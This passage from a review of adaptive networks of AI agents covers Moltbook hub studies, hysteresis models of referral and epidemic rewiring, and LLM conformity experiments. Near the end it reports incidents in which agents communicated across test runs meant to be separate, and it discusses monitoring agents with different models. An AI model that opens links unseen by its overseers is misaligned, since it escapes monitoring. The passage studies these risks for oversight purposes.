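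Under that assumption, the model works fairly well. After Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted it to the agents' linking decisions, its predictions of each type's share of communication over 100 steps were off by about 10 percent on average.

### Hubs on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened on January 28, 2026. Its network is far larger than those in these experiments, but researchers have no control over the participants.

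Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, combined all the comments and replies they could retrieve up to February 2 into one network of 17,417 agents. The top 10 percent received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Under the proportional rule, the top 10 percent hold about 32 percent of the links, so attention on Moltbook was more concentrated. But that top 10 percent still comprised about 1,700 agents, far from the single hub that appears when γ is well above 1.

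Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, seem to contradict this. They built a separate network for almost every day from January 28 to February 8 and ranked agents by PageRank, a centrality measure that gives more weight to attention from agents who receive attention themselves. The share held by the top few agents dropped sharply after the first days, and the agents at the top kept changing. They conclude that Moltbook had no lasting core.

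The two findings are compatible, because Hou and Ji looked at the top 10 percent of agents, while Li and colleagues looked at no more than the top ten agents. Only 19 agents were active on the first day, so the top ten would have held over half of the total even under an equal split. A week later there were more than 23,000, and ten agents would have held 0.04 percent under an equal split. Much of the drop therefore comes from the growth in the number of agents. The turnover among the top agents is better evidence against preferential attachment, which requires leaders to keep their lead. A cumulative network can't show whether they do, because it adds up the attention that different agents received on different days.

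The totals that Li and colleagues report also suggest that a few agents wrote a large share of the comments, but that comments received were spread much more evenly. The three most active commenters wrote about a quarter of all comments, while the ten most commented-on accounts received under 2 percent. Ranking agents by activity would therefore put a few accounts far ahead, even though they received relatively little attention.

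Votes were spread much more unequally than comments. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 days, during which the top 1 percent of accounts received 97 percent of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter averaged 1.9. The medians were much closer, at 21 and 1. Preferential attachment could explain the gap, but Price and colleagues list several other possible explanations. Early accounts had more days to collect votes, less competition and perhaps help from the platform, and their operators may have been more skilled.

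Most accounts were also hardly active long enough to build a position in the network. Nearly half acted only once, and the median account was active for about two and a half minutes. Price and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, likewise found prominent hubs and few two-way exchanges about five days after the launch.

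A better test of preferential attachment would use links that last, such as follows, and record when each one formed. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, did examine followers and found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers. Follower counts correlated with karma, the site's reputation score, at 0.43. They interpret this as agents choosing to follow trustworthy peers, but accounts with many followers may just collect more votes. The sample was only 3,050 posts, and an AI agent did part of the analysis.

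It is also unclear how much of this behavior comes from the agents themselves, since people built them, wrote their instructions and could tell them what to post. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI for this reason. Price and colleagues add that the site did little or nothing to check whether a person or an agent ran an account, and that researchers can't use public data to separate human prompting from an agent's own choices. A burst of links to one account may come from a single owner running many bots.

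A network is adaptive only if its links also change the agents. Li and colleagues found little sign of this on Moltbook. Agents didn't move toward the topics or style of their own most upvoted posts, and their writing didn't become more like another agent's after they commented on that agent's post. A hub in such a network can attract much attention and still have little influence on what other agents do.

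## Thresholds that are hard to reverse: how a network jumps between states

Hysteresis is possible when an adaptive network can have two stable states under the same conditions, a case that Zhang and Krishnamurthy's theorem excludes by assumption. Physicists and economists have shown how two such states can arise when nodes find new partners through existing ones, or when nodes avoid infected partners.

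### Finding partners through partners

Marsili, Vega-Redondo and Slanina, in *The Rise and Fall of a Networked Society*, model people who find new contacts partly through old ones, as job seekers often do. Three things happen at random:

1. At rate η, each node links to a node picked at random.
2. At rate ξ, each node asks one of its partners for a referral. The partner names another of its own partners, and the node links to it unless the two are already linked.
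3. At rate λ, each link disappears.

Let s be the share of referral attempts that create a new link. Gains and losses balance when the mean degree is

c = 2(η + ξs)/λ,

where the 2 appears because every link counts toward two nodes. Suppose that η is 0.01λ and ξ is 5λ. If no referral succeeds, the mean degree is 0.02. If 80 percent succeed, it is about 8.

The feedback arises because s depends on c. In a sparse network, most nodes have no partner to refer them to others, and the few small groups soon run out of new links to make. In a dense network, a node's partner has many other partners, most of them not yet linked to the node, so referrals usually succeed and replace links as they decay.

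Marsili and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 nodes, with random search at 1 percent of the decay rate. As ξ rose, the network stayed nearly empty up to a critical value, where a giant component appeared and the mean degree jumped. When ξ fell again, the network stayed dense below that value and collapsed only at a second, lower one. Between the two values, both states were stable. This range shrank as random search became more frequent, and it disappeared once the search rate exceeded about 5 percent of the decay rate. Frequent random search gives nodes enough contacts to start using referrals, so the network no longer gets stuck in the sparse state.

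The exact thresholds are hard to calculate even for this simple model. Marsili and colleagues also derived approximate equations, which reproduce the jump but put the end of the two-state range at about 23 percent of λ instead of 5 percent. The predicted jump also depends on the model's rules. In a similar earlier model, a node whose referral fails links to another node at random, and a node loses all its links at once. The same type of calculation predicts no jump in that model.

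Ehrhardt, Marsili and Vega-Redondo, in *Phenomenological Models of Socio-Economic Network Dynamics*, found jumps and hysteresis in a wider family of models. In one of them, each node meets random others at rate η. If a chain of links already connects two nodes that meet, they always link, perhaps because shared acquaintances make trust easier. Otherwise they link with a small probability ε. While all groups are small, nearly every meeting is between strangers, so the mean degree is 2ηε/λ. A giant component forms when this reaches 1, the same threshold as in the random network. But in this model the component's members link to each other far more readily than strangers do, so it immediately grows further and the transition is abrupt.

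The hysteresis is easiest to see in numbers. With ε = 0.2, a rough estimate that treats the dense network as random gives these mean degrees:

| Meeting rate divided by decay rate (η/λ) | Starting from a sparse network | Starting from a dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Raising η/λ from 2.3 to 2.6 takes a sparse network from a mean degree of 0.9 to 5.2. Lowering the ratio back to 2.3 reduces the mean degree only to 4.5. By this estimate, the dense network collapses when η/λ falls to about 1.4. The real collapse probably happens at a somewhat higher ratio, because Ehrhardt and colleagues found that calculations of this kind overstate the range in which both states can persist.

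The closest counterpart among AI agents would be a marketplace where agents recommend suppliers to each other. It might stay empty for a long time, fill up suddenly and then survive a period of poor conditions. This resilience is useful if the trade is useful, but an operator may assume that a full marketplace is healthy and not notice how close it is to the collapse point.

### Avoiding infected partners

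Gross, D'Lima and Blasius, in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, model a disease that people can catch again after they recover. In each time step, an infected node infects each healthy neighbor with probability p and recovers with probability r. A healthy node cuts its link to each infected neighbor with probability w and links to a random healthy node instead, so the number of links never changes.

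An outbreak can start only if one infected node infects more than one other before it recovers. Without rewiring, the node has ⟨k⟩ partners, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, and stays infected for about 1/r steps. It therefore infects about p⟨k⟩/r others, and the threshold is p* = r/⟨k⟩. With rewiring, its partners gradually leave, and after t steps it has only ⟨k⟩exp(−wt) of them. Adding up its infections over 1/r steps and setting the total to 1 gives

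p* = w / (⟨k⟩(1 − exp(−w/r))).

In a network with a mean degree of 20 and a recovery rate of 0.002, an infection lasts about 500 steps, and the threshold p* without rewiring is 0.002/20 = 0.0001. At a rewiring rate of 0.02, exp(−w/r) is close to zero and p* is about 0.02/20 = 0.001, so avoidance raises the threshold for starting an outbreak about tenfold.

Every link taken from an infected node goes to a healthy one, so the healthy nodes form a dense cluster during a large outbreak. An infection that gets into the cluster has many links to spread along, which lets an established outbreak survive at infection rates too low to start one. At a rewiring rate of w = 0.02, the equations that Gross and colleagues use to approximate the model put the lower threshold, below which an established outbreak dies out, at an infection rate of about p = 0.00065. At p = 0.0008, the disease can't invade a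 healthy network, but the equations also have a stable state with about 83 percent of nodes infected. In that state, healthy nodes average about 40 links and infected ones about 16.

An operator can prevent an outbreak by keeping p just below 0.001, but ending one that has already taken hold requires reducing p by about another third. Gross and colleagues warn that a disease that seems minor while it is rare can be very hard to fight once established.

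They also suggest that information, opinions and beliefs could spread in a similar way. In a marketplace of AI agents, the infection might be a false price or a corrupted instruction. Buyers who detect it drop the affected sellers and move to sellers that still seem reliable. If one of those sellers then picks up the fault, it passes the fault to far more buyers than it had before.

This analogy could fail in several ways. Agents may be unable to tell which partners have the fault. They may need to hear a false claim from several partners before they repeat it, whereas one contact is enough to pass on a disease. They may drop a bad partner without replacing it, in which case no dense cluster forms.

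### Why adaptation can make a transition abrupt

Kuehn and Bick (2020), in *A Universal Route to Explosive Phenomena*, explain why so many models start to jump when researchers add a feature such as rewiring. Let x be a quantity that is zero on one side of a threshold, such as the share of infected nodes. While x is small, it often follows

dx/dt = gx + ax²,

where g is negative below the threshold and positive above it. If a is negative, growth slows as x rises, and x settles at −g/a. This value is small just above the threshold, so the transition is continuous. If a is positive, growth speeds up as x rises, so x runs away to some distant state and the transition is abrupt.

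An added feature usually changes a as well as g. Kuehn and Bick argue that nothing normally prevents a from changing sign unless the system has a special symmetry. Strengthening the feature enough will therefore generally turn a continuous transition into an abrupt one, or the reverse.

In the disease model with a mean degree of 20, the sign of *a* changes when the rewiring rate reaches 21/19 of the recovery rate, or about 0.0022 for a recovery rate of 0.002. The transition stays continuous at slower rewiring rates, which qualifies the statement by Gross and colleagues that jumps occur at every rewiring rate above zero.

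The argument makes abrupt transitions among adaptive AI agents plausible, but it can't establish that a particular network will have one. In practice, the feature might never become strong enough to cause one. The argument also depends on a few averages describing the whole system well, and they may not do so for a small or tightly clustered group of agents.

### What experiments on LLM agents have tested

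To test directly for hysteresis, researchers would raise the rewiring rate among LLM agents, lower it again and compare the two paths. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, for example, used the same rewiring rule in every condition.

*Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment. It simulated about 1,000 social media users, starting from real networks. In each of 2,000 steps, one user wrote a post and then, with a fixed probability, unfollowed one account and followed another, with a language model choosing the accounts. In a network of people discussing COVID-19 vaccines, modularity fell faster when rewiring was more frequent, and the paper reports no jump. The runs were too short to rule out a jump, since even at a probability of 0.5 the average user rewired only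 about once. Gu and colleagues also kept the probability constant within each run, so they could not observe hysteresis.

A little more evidence comes from simpler agents that learn by trial and error. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), such agents played a cooperation game under three levels of restriction on rewiring. Near a critical payoff setting, cooperation lasted when agents could rewire freely and declined when they could not. This suggests that rewiring can move a group across a threshold, but comparing separate runs doesn't show whether the group would cross back.

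Researchers have measured hysteresis in LLM agents by changing something other than the rewiring rate. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had agents repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

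where m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own bias. A group can have two stable states only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak. At β = 2, for example, h has to lie between about −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60 percent of the 100 opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and about 30 percent did for the ChatGPT model.

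De Marzo and colleagues then added "stubborn" agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents. They went in small steps from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and back. The group switched sides at a different point in each direction. Part of this gap may be delay, because each agent updated only about once per step before measurement. In a separate, more convincing test, 35 stubborn agents joined the group and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had brought. On a topic where the model had a strong bias, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left.

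This shows that a temporary connection to other agents can have a lasting effect, but it isn't a test of rewiring, because the links among the 50 regular agents never changed.

Other models may not behave this way. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed three small open models on a grid where each agent saw only its four neighbors. The models' own biases outweighed the neighbors' influence, and opinions shifted gradually, with no true phase transition. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, also did not show two stable states on the only topic for which De Marzo and colleagues describe its behavior in detail.

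The number of links an agent has can affect how easily its contacts influence it. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running on Mistral 7B how many of their contacts had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so. When 20 of 100 had, the probability of sharing was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. Rewiring that gives an agent more links could therefore make it easier to influence, even if the same proportion of its contacts share.

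Whether a jump occurred also depended on the post's content. On a sparse random network of 1,000 agents, a post supporting gun rights jumped to about 73 percent of agents once about 1.6 percent had shared it at the start. The three other posts spread gradually on the same network. Because agents could not take back a post, the experiment shows tipping points but could not test whether they can be reversed.

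### When someone outside changes the links

A government order or a software update can change many links at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. Any application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working for up to 19 days.

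The episode resembles a hysteresis test, because someone removed a set of links and later made them available again. The change was reversible if usage returned to its earlier level, but if many applications stayed with their replacements, the network's state depended on its history. No public data seem to show where the traffic went or how much came back.

Even good data would need careful interpretation, because developers might keep a replacement for reasons that don't involve feedback between agents, such as its lower price, the work of switching back or fear of another withdrawal. Stronger evidence of feedback would show that agents kept using a replacement because their partners had also moved to it.

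Agents can also create links that nobody planned. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases in 2026 in which agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. A map of the approved connections would not show such links, so monitoring has to include what agents exchange.

### Warning signs and prevention

Near many thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In Kuehn and Bick's equation, a small disturbance just below the threshold shrinks at a rate of about −g, so it halves in about 7 time units at g = −0.1 and in about 69 at g = −0.01. An operator could introduce a harmless error into a few agents and measure how long the rest take to stop repeating it. If that time keeps growing from month to month, the network may be approaching a threshold.

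Slow recovery doesn't indicate how large the coming change will be. The recovery rate depends on g, while a determines whether the transition is continuous or abrupt, so recovery slows in the same way before both kinds. This warning also requires the system to approach the threshold gradually, which doesn't happen when there is a sudden withdrawal or update. In a small network, a chance fluctuation can trigger the jump before the system reaches the threshold.

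Group size can be a different warning sign. In the model where shared acquaintances make linking easier, the sparse network is random, and the average agent belongs to a group of about 1/(1 − c) agents, where c is the mean degree. That is 5 agents at c = 0.8 and 100 at c = 0.99. The total number of links rises by only about a quarter over the same interval, an increase that would probably attract little attention.

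The researchers who named rewiring as a risk propose tracking the share of interactions between AI systems, the formation of clusters and the centrality of AI nodes. A rising share of AI-to-AI interactions could show that a marketplace is filling up. Clusters could reveal a split, or healthy agents crowding together during an outbreak. Centrality could identify the agents whose failure would affect the most others. But operators can't tell from a snapshot of all three whether a network has one stable state or two, so they also need records of how the network responded to earlier changes.

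Simulation could help find thresholds before deployment. Baumann and Starnini measured how single agents responded to different numbers of contacts, with 200 queries for each combination. From these measurements, they predicted how posts would spread through whole networks, including most of the tipping behavior, without running every agent. Predictions that ignored how many contacts an agent had were often wrong. Their method assumes fixed links and agents without memory. Extending it to rewiring would require similar measurements of when agents drop partners and whom they choose instead.

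Gradual updates give operators time to notice slow recovery and stop. They help less after a jump, when an operator may have to undo much more than the last update. In an outbreak like the one in the disease model, pausing new links while agents drop faulty partners might also help by keeping a dense healthy cluster from forming. The pause would prevent some useful trade, and nobody appears to have tested it with AI agents.

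Using several models reduces the chance that updating or withdrawing one of them affects every agent at once. It may also make a group harder to tip, since models differ in their biases and in how strongly they follow a majority. De Marzo and colleagues used a single model in each group, so their results don't test this. Anderson recommends that systems monitoring agents use different models from the agents, ideally from another model family, because copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation.
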